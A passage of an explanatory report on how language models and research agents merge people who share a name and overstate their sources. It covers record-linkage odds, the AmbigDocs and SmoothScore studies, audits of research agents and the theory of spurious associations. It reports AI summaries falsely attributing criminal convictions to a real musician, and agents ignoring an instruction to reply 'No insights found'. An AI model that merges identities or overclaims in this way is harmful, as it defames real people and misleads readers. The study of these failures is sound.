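The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of a similar error. An AI Overview falsely stated that he had convictions for sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm. The radio station CKOM reported that MacIsaac learned of it in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with the summary and cancelled his performance. The First Nation later apologised publicly. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that MacIsaac attributed the claims to online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last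 name and sought $1.5 million from Google. He dropped the suit in July 2026, according to CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026), so no court tested his explanation.

### Identity as a probability

A shared surname is some evidence that two documents concern the same person, and statisticians have a method for measuring how much. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who worked at Canada's national statistics office, published the standard theory of *record linkage*, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same person. Their method uses two probabilities for each detail, such as a home town or a birth date:

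- m is the probability that the detail agrees if the records describe the same person.
- u is the probability that it agrees if they describe different people.

If the detail agrees, the *likelihood ratio* is m/u. A ratio of 20 means that agreement is 20 times as likely for one person as for two. If the detail disagrees, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally below 1. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for each detail gives the final odds:

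final odds = starting odds × ratio for detail 1 × ratio for detail 2 × …

Suppose that ten people are called Ana Quorle. One is the finance director of Port Ebble Ferries, and the court record is equally likely to concern any of the ten. The odds that it concerns the finance director are 1 to 9. Now suppose that the court record and the company's website give the same home town, and that each of the other Quorles has a 1 in 20 chance of matching it. If the two sources would certainly agree about the same woman, the match has a likelihood ratio of 20, which multiplies the odds to 20 to 9. A shared birth date with a ratio of 50 raises them to 1,000 to 9.

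| Evidence | Odds that the two are the same woman | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Name and home town | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| Name, home town and birth date | 1,000 to 9 | 99% |

Two strangers share an exact birth date far less often than one time in 50. The lower ratio allows for errors in the records. If a website has already confused the two women, it may show one woman's birth date on a page about the other, and the dates will then match because of that mistake.

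A disagreement can be equally informative. If the birth dates differed, and that divided the odds by 50, the odds would fall from 20:9 to 2:45, a probability of about 4%. A missing birth date would leave the probability at 69%.

These figures affect Claim 2, that someone whom a court had fined for insider trading signed the charter. If the other five premises are each 95% likely, the claim is at least 44% likely when the identity is 69% likely, and at least 74% likely when the identity is 99% likely. Once the identity is 99% likely, a writer would gain more by checking the other premises than by looking for another matching detail about the two women.

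The multiplication is valid only if the details are independent. Other women called Ana Quorle who share the director's home town must be no more likely than the rest to share her birth date. Some pairs of details fail this test. Suppose the two sources also name the same secondary school, and 1 in 20 of the other Quorles would match that too. Multiplying by 20 again would give odds of 400 to 9, or 98%. But if everyone from the town attends the same secondary school, the matching school adds no evidence and the correct probability is still 69%.

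Names and towns can also depend on each other, since families pass on names and often stay in one place. If half of the other Quorles lived in the director's home town, the ratio for a matching town would be 2 instead of 20. The odds would then be 2 to 9, a probability of 18%.

The starting odds matter too. If 100 people had that name instead of ten, the probability of a correct match would be 17% after the home town matched and 91% after the birth date matched as well. Searching the web seldom shows how many people share a name, because many of them have no web page.

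In *Namesakes*, Vasilyev, Altun and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem while building a dataset of ambiguous names. They took 1,000 mentions of people, places and organisations from news articles and gave annotators three to ten possible Wikipedia matches for each. In 724 cases, the mention did not refer to any entry in the collection. This shows the danger of assuming that one of the known candidates must be right, though the share would not hold for the web in general, because they deliberately searched for easily confused names and their collection held only 4,148 Wikipedia entries.

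### The cost of a wrong merge

A missed merge usually leaves two accounts that are correct but incomplete. A report that fails to connect the finance director with the fine omits something the reader might want to know, but a later source can still supply the connection. A wrong merge produces false statements about a real person, and can produce many at once. In Munich, confusing one company with another led to accusations about business partners, phone calls and invoices.

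Wrong merges also spread, because identity is transitive. Suppose six pages are about one Ana Quorle and four are about another. If a model groups the pages correctly but then links one page from the first group to one from the second, it implicitly treats all ten as being about the same woman. This creates 24 false pairings, because each of the six pages is now matched with each of the four. The merged biography may still read smoothly, giving readers no reason to check it.

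The odds from the previous calculation can be compared directly with these costs. If a correct decision costs nothing, asserting the identity is worthwhile when:

odds of identity > cost of a wrong merge / cost of a missed merge

If falsely linking the finance director to insider trading would be 20 times as harmful as leaving out a true link, the odds that the records describe the same person should be above 20 before the model links them. The matching home town gives odds of about 2.2, which is far too low. With the birth date the odds are about 111, which is enough. If the link were instead to membership of a chess club, the two errors might be equally harmful, and odds just above 1 would be enough.

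Fellegi and Sunter's method uses two thresholds. Record pairs that score above the upper threshold count as matches, pairs that score below the lower one count as non-matches, and a person reviews those in between. A model that answers immediately has no reviewer, but it can search for another detail or keep the two records separate in its answer.

In some settings a missed merge is the worse error. A bank that compares its customers with a sanctions list may accept extra possible matches, because staff review them before taking action. A hospital that fails to link a patient's two records may overlook a penicillin allergy, although linking two different patients is also dangerous. When a model's report about named people is published, nobody checks the matches before readers see them, so it needs the stricter standard.

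### How earlier models handled namesakes

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built *AmbigDocs*, a large test of whether models distinguish between entities that share a name. They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people, places and things with the same name. For each name, they looked for two passages about different entities. The passages had to share a run of four to nine words, so that they covered similar topics without being near copies. GPT-4 then wrote questions that the two passages answered differently. The researchers used the questions that passed their filters to train a smaller model, which wrote the remaining questions. They then searched passages about other entities with the same name for more answers.

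The result was a set of 36,098 questions with almost three correct answers each on average. In a sample of 100 that the researchers checked by hand, about six had a flaw. One question asks in which state Judge Day was born, and the passages describe three judges of that name. A complete answer gives every birthplace together with the full name of the judge it belongs to. Lee and colleagues distinguished four types of incomplete answer:

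| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Gives some of the answers, each with the right full name | William Louis Day came from Ohio and Charles Bernard Day from Alabama. |
| No answer | Declines to answer | The passages do not give this information. |
| Ambiguous | Gives one answer without indicating which namesake it concerns | Judge Day came from Ohio. |
| Merged | Gives several answers as if they concerned one entity | Judge Day came from Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio. |

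They considered the merged answer the most problematic. The ambiguous answer can be acceptable if one namesake is much better known than the others.

A program sorted the answers by looking for the expected words, and its labels agreed closely with a human annotator's. The table shows results for five models that received only relevant passages, first without guidance and then with two worked examples of complete answers. GPT-4 answered 500 of the questions, and the other models answered 7,220.

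| Model | Complete, no examples | Merged, no examples | Complete, two examples | Merged, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 21.0% | 58.6% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 18.9% | 43.5% | 18.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 21.0% | 20.3% | 21.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 20.2% | 10.1% | 18.6% |

Without worked examples, the share of complete answers varied widely between models, but all five merged namesakes in about a fifth of their answers. The examples clearly reduced merging only in GPT-4.

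Llama 2 7B was asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930, but the model gave both periods to a single senator, whose career would have spanned a century. A simple check of the dates would have shown that this was impossible, without any outside knowledge.

The models had much less trouble with one passage at a time. GPT-4's answers contained 86% of the words of the correct answer when it saw one passage, and 63% when it saw several. Part of that gap reflects answers that covered only one namesake. In every setting, at least 84% of the words in the models' answers came from the passages they were given. A check that only tests whether an answer's words appear in the sources would therefore miss many merges, because the mistake is in whom the words describe.

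The test was easier than web research in one way, because each passage came with the title of its Wikipedia article, such as "Nengren Temple (Guangzhou)", which often identified the entity. Web pages seldom have such labels. But the test was harder in another way, because its questions were deliberately ambiguous. A user who asks about the finance director of Port Ebble Ferries has already specified one woman.

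All five models are now several generations old, so these percentages are historical. The Munich and MacIsaac cases show that a widely used product was still merging entities in the winter of 2025–26, but two cases are too few to show how often.

### Separate inside the model, merged in the answer

When a model merges two namesakes in an answer, it may never have separated them, or it may have separated them and then combined them. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied the first possibility in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, then adjusts the list over successive layers of calculation to reflect the surrounding text. If the model distinguishes two namesakes, the lists for mentions of one should be more similar to each other than to the lists for the other.

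The researchers tested this on about 160,000 sentences with GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their score is higher when a model keeps all mentions of an entity in one group and other entities out of it, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between about 0.8 and 0.9 on names shared by several entities. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at the eighth. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at first but clearly separate by the eighth layer.

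The models also had to recognise one entity under different names, which matters for companies that trade under several. They scored between 0.66 and 0.8 on this task, and less when the names had little in common. The Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia has also played as Taugrés, and for names as different as these Llama 2 7B scored only about 0.5. Such failures lead to missed merges, and they also affected what the model wrote. The researchers had the model complete sentences about where organisations had their headquarters or when they were founded, using different names for the same organisation. It gave its most common completion 71% of the time when the names were similar and 39% of the time when they were very different. That comparison covered only 20 organisations of each kind.

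A model can separate two entities well internally and still answer incorrectly. In another experiment, the researchers took the numbers that Llama 2 13B had produced for an entity such as San Diego, inserted them into a new prompt, and asked the model whether they referred to San Diego or San Francisco. It chose correctly about 74% of the time at best, where guessing would give 50%. It was somewhat more accurate for entities with better separation, but the correlation was only 0.18. After identifying the right entity, a model must still attach the right facts to it, which involves other internal mechanisms.

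The high separation scores also need some caution because the researchers measured them after compressing the numbers with a method that finds the directions in which labelled groups differ most. The scores therefore show that information about identity was present, but not that the models used it when writing. The study also left out entities with fewer than five mentions, including the kind of obscure person for whom a name may be almost the only information a model has.

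Systems that store facts for later searches can reduce the risk by recording more than a name. *AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns text into a network of entities and relations. It stores each name with a type, so Paris the city and Paris the person can remain separate entries. Types would not separate two finance directors called Ana Quorle, or two publishers with similar names, because both entries in each pair would have the same type. The system would also need details that differ between them, such as a birth date or a company registration number.

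## How often do research agents claim more than their sources jointly support?

Entity merging is one way a report can go beyond its sources, but researchers have mostly counted broader failures, from slightly overconfident conclusions to figures that appear in no source. The failure rates they found for commercial research agents range from about one claim in nine to nearly every statement. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted.

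### Summaries with a known answer

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested five models of that year on summarising two to ten documents at a time. To score the summaries automatically, they had to know exactly what each document contained, so they used two existing collections, one of news articles and one of conversations, whose makers had first listed facts and opinions, called *insights*, and then generated documents around them. They picked groups of documents that shared insights on a subtopic and asked each model for a bullet list of what the group contained about that subtopic. GPT-4o-mini compared the bullet points with the known insights, and any bullet point that matched none counted as hallucinated.

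By this measure, hallucinated content made up as much as 45% of the news summaries and 75% of the conversation summaries. Going from two documents to ten changed the rate by no more than about five percentage points for most models, although they missed more of the insights. Hallucination rates rose by about 10 points on news and 4 on conversations when the models had to list only insights that appeared in more than one document, which forced them to compare sources.

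In another test, the researchers named a subtopic that none of the documents discussed and told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most reliable, but even on news it wrote a summary 29% of the time.

The 75% figure includes more than invented claims. When the researchers read more than 700 bullet points, most of the errors they found were points that were off the subtopic, repetitive or too general to be useful. In the news summaries, fabrication accounted for between 0% and 9% of each model's errors. Distorted details, such as one person's opinion presented as a general claim, were more common, at 9% to 37%. Some correct bullet points were also marked as hallucinations, mostly because they combined two broad ideas and the scoring matched each bullet point to a single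 insight.

A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement, if it misrepresents the balance of its sources. DeYoung and colleagues tested this on 9,095 films. A small language model rated how favourable each summary sounded, and the researchers compared the ratings with the share of positive reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes, using R², which is 1 when the ratings track the reviews perfectly. GPT-4's summaries scored 0.81, compared with 0.70 for those by the website's staff and between 0.16 and 0.61 for those by the other models.

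The researchers then took films with mixed reviews and deleted some of the positive or negative reviews, which should have shifted the summaries accordingly. GPT-4's fit fell to 0.46, and the models' summaries generally changed little unless the mix of reviews changed a lot. Reordering the reviews also changed most models' verdicts. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the published verdicts during training. If so, a summary could be correct without coming from its sources, but they could not rule out other explanations.

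They ran similar tests on medical reviews, where the evidence is weaker. Their tool for detecting whether a summary reported a significant treatment effect agreed with the underlying statistics only 69% of the time, even on summaries written by people.

### How SmoothScore grades a conclusion

These tests had known answers, which open-ended research questions lack. In October 2026 Singha Roy and colleagues published SmoothScore, a method that grades a report's conclusions against the documents the report cites. It measures how far each conclusion is smoothed, meaning partly supported but stronger than the evidence as a whole warrants.

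First, GPT-5-mini extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps every hedge. Dropping a word like "usually" at this stage would create the kind of overstatement the method is meant to find.

Two agents then go through the full text of each cited document. A *support agent* collects passages that back the claim, and a *skeptic agent* collects passages that contradict or limit it. The skeptic agent also records limits that the claim already states and successes of rival approaches, but labels these separately because they do not necessarily count against the claim.

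Next, the method groups the passages by *aspect*, meaning the part of the claim they bear on. In the image-generation example, Emu3's win in human ratings and its lower score on an automatic test both go under performance, while passages about how well the approach fits the training of language models go under another. This stops the final judge from weighing a result about speed against one about quality.

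Finally, GPT-5 reads the grouped evidence and looks for the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to it:

| Score | Smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison but keep the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the central conclusion |

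The judge must do more than count the passages for and against a claim. One report predicted that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The agents found 61 passages in favour and 77 against, yet the claim scored only 2. Many of the objections concerned tasks without a reliable automatic check, and the report had not said that the method would work everywhere or replace all others.

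### More overstatement than invention

Singha Roy and colleagues scored reports from seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets, choosing questions whose answers must draw on many documents. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models used ordinary web search, and the other three systems were dedicated research agents. DR Tulu and QUEST are open models. Each range below gives a system's lowest and highest results across the datasets.

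| System | Claims scored 3 or more | Claims scored 4 or 5 | Claims scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 0–1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 0–1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0–1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 0–1% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | 0–3% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 1–7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | 0–2% |

More than 22% of claims scored 3 or higher for every system on every dataset. Gemini Deep Research did worst, and it also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but for any one system, reports with more citations were hardly worse than the rest, so a long source list alone does not seem to cause the problem.

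The right-hand column is the most useful for distinguishing overstatement from invention. Of the 2,187 conclusions that the five proprietary systems produced on the largest dataset, about 1,140 scored 3 or more, but only two scored 5. When these systems got a main conclusion wrong, they nearly always had some real evidence for it but overstated what that evidence showed.

Research agents may still invent things that SmoothScore misses. It examines only a report's main conclusions, so it would miss an invented date or a false link between two people in a supporting paragraph. A claim can also score 3 or 4 despite containing a *fabricated association*. One report claimed that three techniques for making models cheaper to run would together keep response times from growing as models got larger. Its sources showed that each technique could help in some settings, but each had drawbacks, and no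 source had tested the three together. The missing linking premise was that their benefits would add up when combined. The claim scored 3 because part of it had support.

Singha Roy and colleagues call this pattern *unsupported composition*. They also describe *scope expansion*, in which a result from one setting becomes a general rule, and *premature closure*, in which a system treats an open question as settled. In one case of premature closure, a system wrote that a training method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of hospitals holding different kinds of patient data, when the sources showed that the method only reduced it. That claim scored 5, so even the highest score does not always mean that a system made something up.

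### How far people agreed with the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher almost as often, giving the same score for 56% of claims and a score within one point for 93%.

A one-point difference matters at the boundary between 2 and 3. Of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, the first annotator agreed on only 62%. The annotator thought the rest needed at most an added caveat. The percentages in the table could therefore be noticeably too high, although the judge may also have missed some smoothed claims.

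The ranking of systems looks more reliable than the percentages. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the first annotator all ranked Luna above DR Tulu and DR Tulu above Gemini Deep Research. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Gemini Deep Research's claims an average score of 4.42, while the annotator gave them 2.71. Even the checker in *DeepFact* (2026), which was built for research reports, was only 83.4% accurate on its own test.

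### What changed when models read the pages

Some smoothing may occur because the systems cite pages they have barely read. On the largest dataset, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the others it relied on search snippets, typically about 585 characters long, which seldom include a study's limitations. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, but its search tool returns encrypted page content, so the researchers couldn't tell how much it had read of the pages it didn't open.

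Singha Roy and colleagues had both models answer 61 questions again. In some runs, the models received the full text of every document their first report cited and could not search. Some runs also included instructions to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly warrant it. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

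| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change helped somewhat on its own, and together they removed more than half of the smoothed claims. The reports based on full documents were longer than the originals, so the models did not achieve this by writing less.

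One question asked for a comparison of LIMO and s1, two papers on training reasoning models. After a web search, Luna wrote that LIMO "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance". This answer scored 4. When Luna had the full text of both papers, it reported LIMO's higher scores but noted that the two studies had run their tests differently, so the numbers did not prove LIMO better. This answer scored 1. The first answer had assumed, without saying so, that both papers measured performance in the same way.

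An agent can open its sources and still overclaim if it sees only part of each page. On the same dataset, QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited, yet 55% of its claims scored 3 or more. A second model read the pages and gave QUEST only extracts related to its search, which could easily leave out evidence against its conclusion.

### Audits of whole answers and reports

SmoothScore does not cover the many smaller statements around a report's conclusions. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined such statements by putting 303 questions to nine search and research systems. They split the answers into statements and had GPT-5 compare each statement with each source the system had listed. They counted a relevant statement as unsupported if no single source backed it.

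In results from August 2025, the unsupported share was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 53.6% for Gemini, 74.6% for YouChat, 90.2% for Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) repeats these findings and suggests that they arise because search tools retrieve pages on the same topic as a claim, whether those pages support or contradict it.

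The highest rates are uncertain for three reasons. GPT-5 judged only 22.5% of Perplexity's statements relevant, which left about seven per answer. The researchers could not read about 15% of the listed pages and excluded them, so a statement based on one of those pages could look unsupported. GPT-5's verdicts also correlated only moderately with people's verdicts, at 0.62 over 100 comparisons.

The rule that one source must support the whole statement is a more basic problem for cross-source claims. If a report stated Claim 1, that Quorle signed the charter, and listed Notes A and B, the claim would be unsupported under this rule because neither note is enough alone. The study therefore counts valid inferences and fabricated associations together, and its results do not show how many there were of each.

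*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) applied a narrower test to investment reports from four commercial agents, checking each claim against the pages cited for it. For OpenAI's agent, 11% of claims did not appear on those pages, and for Grok, 34% did not. Between 3% and 13% of claims could not be checked, often because the link was too general or did not open. About four in five claims were numerical, such as a company's revenue, which a single page can usually settle. The study therefore tests how accurately agents copy facts more than how well they combine them.

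Yu and colleagues ran two open research agents on 100 tasks each and had GPT-5 check the reports for synthesis hallucination, the filling of gaps with unsupported material. GPT-5 found it in 25 reports from Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5, and in 80 from Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash. The agents differed in both design and model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The judge also looked for reports that ignored conflicts between sources or relied too heavily on one of them, and found 10 and 23.

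One task was to determine whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year could measurably benefit its region. The agent found estimates of 0.0114 jobs created per departing seat for the smallest airports and 0.005 for somewhat larger ones. For 500,000 seats, these would give 5,700 or 2,500 jobs, but the agent reported 1,560, which matches neither. It also put direct spending linked to the airport in Rapid City at $153 million without mentioning that one of its search results gave $295 million. For other airports, it quoted exact job totals from studies it had been unable to open. Checking each source figure separately could miss the wrong total of 1,560, because the error arose when the agent combined the figures.

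### Why the rates are not comparable

The same product can look very different from one study to the next. Perplexity's agent had 97.5% of its statements marked unsupported in one audit, but only 18.5% of its claims were missing from their cited pages in the investment reports. For Gemini, the corresponding figures are 53.6% and 17.3%, while SmoothScore flagged 85–93% of its conclusions. The versions and questions differed, but so did the definitions:

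| Study | Unit counted | Sources allowed | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | Bullet point | A fixed list of insights | It matches no insight on the list |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Relevant statement | Every listed source, one at a time | No single source supports it |
| Haque and colleagues | Extracted claim | The pages cited for that claim | The claim does not appear there |
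| Singha Roy and colleagues | Main conclusion | All cited documents together | It needs more than an added caveat |
| Yu and colleagues | Whole report | Everything the agent retrieved | The report contains weakly supported synthesis |

An error rate can depend heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per report. Suppose every report makes 20 claims, each claim has the same independent chance of being unsupported, and one unsupported claim is enough to flag the report. If 1.4% of claims are unsupported, about 25% of reports will be flagged. If 7.7% are, about 80% will be. The two agents that Yu and colleagues tested could therefore have had far lower error rates per claim than those in the other audits.

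Checking a statement against different sources can reverse the verdict. If a report cites the wrong page for a true statement, but the right page appears elsewhere in its source list, the statement fails the test in the investment study and passes the one that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used. Claim 1 fails when a checker compares it with Notes A and B separately. It would probably score 1 or 2 on SmoothScore, whose judge receives the evidence from both.

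The threshold for counting a conclusion as overstated matters just as much. On the largest SmoothScore dataset, 60% of Claude Sonnet 5's conclusions scored 3 or more, but only 6% scored 4 or more. A report could give either figure as the share the model overstated.

To measure how often agents fabricate associations, researchers would have to pick out the claims that combine sources, judge each claim against all its sources together, and check the premises that connect those sources. SmoothScore comes closest to this because its judge is given all the evidence at once, but it can give the same score to a conclusion that omits a condition and to one that rests on a connection nobody has established.

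## Why does one model produce both sound inferences and false associations?

A model that learns that Raul lives in Paris may reasonably infer that he speaks French, but it may also infer, without good reason, that he writes programs in Java. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) argues that a single process produces both conclusions. The paper calls this process *out-of-context reasoning* because the model draws on facts it learned in training, not on text in its prompt.

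A model that combines documents works mainly from its prompt, so its accuracy also depends on whether it keeps each fact attached to the right person as it reads and whether familiar patterns from training override what the documents say.

### Everyone's city, but only some people's language

Huang and colleagues split 100 fictitious people into five groups of 20 and assigned each group its own city and language, such as Paris and French. They then fine-tuned models on sentences that gave the city of all 100 people but the language of only four people in each group. Finally, they tested whether the models could supply the languages of the other 80 people.

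They repeated the experiment with unrelated facts. One version paired countries of birth with programming languages, with training sentences such as "Daniel Gray was born in Brazil" and "Daniel Gray codes in Assembly". Others paired professions with disliked colours, and sports with styles of music. A counterfactual version paired each city with the wrong language, so that, for example, people in Paris all spoke Japanese.

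The researchers scored each model by ranking ten candidate answers, such as the five cities and five languages, by the probability the model gave them. The table shows the average rank of the intended answer, where 0 means it always came first. A model that had learned only to name some language, and chose among the five at random, would average 2.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
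|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models learned the real association almost perfectly. They also learned many of the arbitrary ones from just four examples per group. Of the 20 scores for arbitrary pairs, 17 are below 2, although a few are close to it. The other three, Qwen's 4.55 and 3.63 and Mistral's 2.10, show no evidence of learning.

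These results may overstate how easily the arbitrary links form. For each model and pairing, the researchers tried six learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model, and reported the one with the best test score. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn such links, but not how often they would in ordinary fine-tuning.

A further test used 500 real names from PopQA, a collection of questions about people and things. The link between birthplace and sport was still artificial, because the researchers paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random. They gave the models the sport for half of the people. Choosing a sport at random would give an average rank of 4.5, and the five models scored between 0.68 and 3.30. Llama's score of 2.29 varied so much between runs that it is weak evidence.

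It is debatable whether the models made a mistake. Someone who had met four Brazilian programmers who all used Assembly, and no Brazilian who used anything else, might well guess that a fifth used it too. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, defend guesses of this kind. If a text describes Mary's childhood in France, her French schools and her books in French, they want a model to assume that she is a native speaker, though the text does not entail it. The sound inference and the false association each rely on a general rule as a linking premise. Plenty of evidence outside the training sentences supports the rule about Paris and French, but only four invented people support the rule about Brazil and Assembly. A model that states both conclusions equally firmly fails to account for this difference in evidence.

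### Why training links the two facts

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a one-layer model, much simpler than the five they tested. The layer uses two tables of numbers, or *matrices*. The *value matrix* turns a person's name into a short list of features, and the *output matrix* turns those features into scores for the possible answers.

*Gradient descent*, the standard training method, changes these numbers in small steps that reduce the model's errors. Many settings would fit the training sentences equally well, but in this simple model gradient descent tends towards those that separate right answers from wrong ones with the smallest possible numbers in the two matrices. A single feature shared by everyone in Paris helps keep the numbers small because it can supply both the city and the language. Raul gets this feature through his city, and it also gives French a high score for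 him. The arithmetic is the same if the second fact is a programming language, because nothing in the calculation represents whether one fact causes the other.

In symbols, the score of answer a for person s and relation r, such as "speaks", is:

score = W(a, s) + W(a, r), where W = W_O × W_Vᵀ

W_O is the output matrix and W_V the value matrix. The researchers compared this *factorised* model with one that stores W as a single matrix. Both versions can represent the same answers, but gradient descent keeps a different quantity small in each:

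- With a single matrix, it keeps down the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W.
- With two matrices, it keeps down ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²). The smallest possible value of this for a given W is the *nuclear norm* of W, the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one independent pattern in the matrix, so a low nuclear norm favours a few shared patterns.

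A small matrix shows the difference. Suppose the training data include Alice's city and language, but only the city for Raul. Each entry measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another, and x is the entry for Raul's language, which the training data do not specify.

| | Paris over Berlin | French over German |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The square of the Frobenius norm is 3 + x², which is smallest when x is 0. The model then makes no prediction about Raul's language. For x between 0 and 1, the square of the nuclear norm is 4 + (1 − x)², which is smallest when x is 1. Raul's row then matches Alice's, and the model predicts French for him as strongly as for her.

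With four people like Alice and 16 like Raul, as in the main experiment, the same calculation gives x = 0.5. This agrees with the general result that Huang and colleagues prove. On a scale where the right answer leads by at least 1 for facts in the training data, its lead for the missing facts is at least:

√(people with both facts / people with only the first fact), up to a maximum of 1

In the factorised model, the right language has a lead over the others as long as the training data includes both facts for at least one person in each group, which helps explain why so few examples were enough. In the single-matrix version, it has no lead. The researchers also trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four, with both facts for only one person per group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the factorised model gave the right answers for everyone else.

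Large language models do keep the two matrices separate, but they have many layers, and the theory covers only one. The proof for the factorised model also assumes that the attention weights on the name and the relation are fixed. Because the theory treats real and arbitrary pairs alike, it cannot explain why the real pair was easier to learn. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned which languages people speak in which cities.

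### Arbitrary links spread unevenly

Mehri and Schütze independently found that models extend arbitrary links and identified a condition under which this happens. They assigned an animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia. They then fine-tuned models on sentences about a fictional book in which Italy's emblem was a crab. The sentences didn't mention continents. They tested whether a model would also associate Munich with a crab, and repeated the experiment with 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and 70 relations, such as a company's headquarters or a town's official language.

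Some relations carried over to new cases far better than others. The best predictor was how accurately a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, could read the original relation before fine-tuning. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on new cases at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for the number of examples, the number of possible answers, how common the names were and how well the model could produce the original fact.

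A model can therefore know a fact without forming new associations from it. Unlike Huang and colleagues, who taught the models where each person lived, Mehri and Schütze relied on facts the models already knew. Their results suggest that a false link spreads most easily through groupings the model already represents in a simple form.

Another proposed cause is what Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) call *path compression*. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, they treat a model's predictions as a search through a network of entities, and find that a path of several steps can collapse into a direct shortcut if the model follows it often during training. A model that has often gone from A to B to C may then go straight from A to C. This would skip the linking premise at B, where a check could reveal that the chain fails.

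### Keeping facts attached to people in the prompt

The three notes about Port Ebble Ferries are in the prompt, so the model has to attach their facts to the right people as it reads. Researchers call this *binding*. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied it with pairs of sentences, such as one placing Alice in the capital of France and another placing Bob in the capital of Thailand. It found that the model's internal numbers for "Alice" and "France" carry a matching tag, called a *binding ID*, and those for "Bob" and "Thailand" carry a different one. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with Bob's tag.

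Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the tags inside a Llama model with 30 billion parameters. Before the change, the model answered 99–100% of the questions correctly. When they swapped only the two countries' tags, accuracy fell to 0–3%, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the people's tags, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Random changes had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags. However, the test involved only two people, and they found another task in which models bind facts differently.

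Longer lists are harder. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that the order in which things appear plays a crucial part in binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order becomes unreliable as the list grows. In a text that contains "Ann loves pie", a model can work out who loves pie in three ways:

- by position, from where the pair stands in the list
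- by wording, from the word "pie" itself
- by a direct pointer to Ann, which the model sets up earlier in its calculation.

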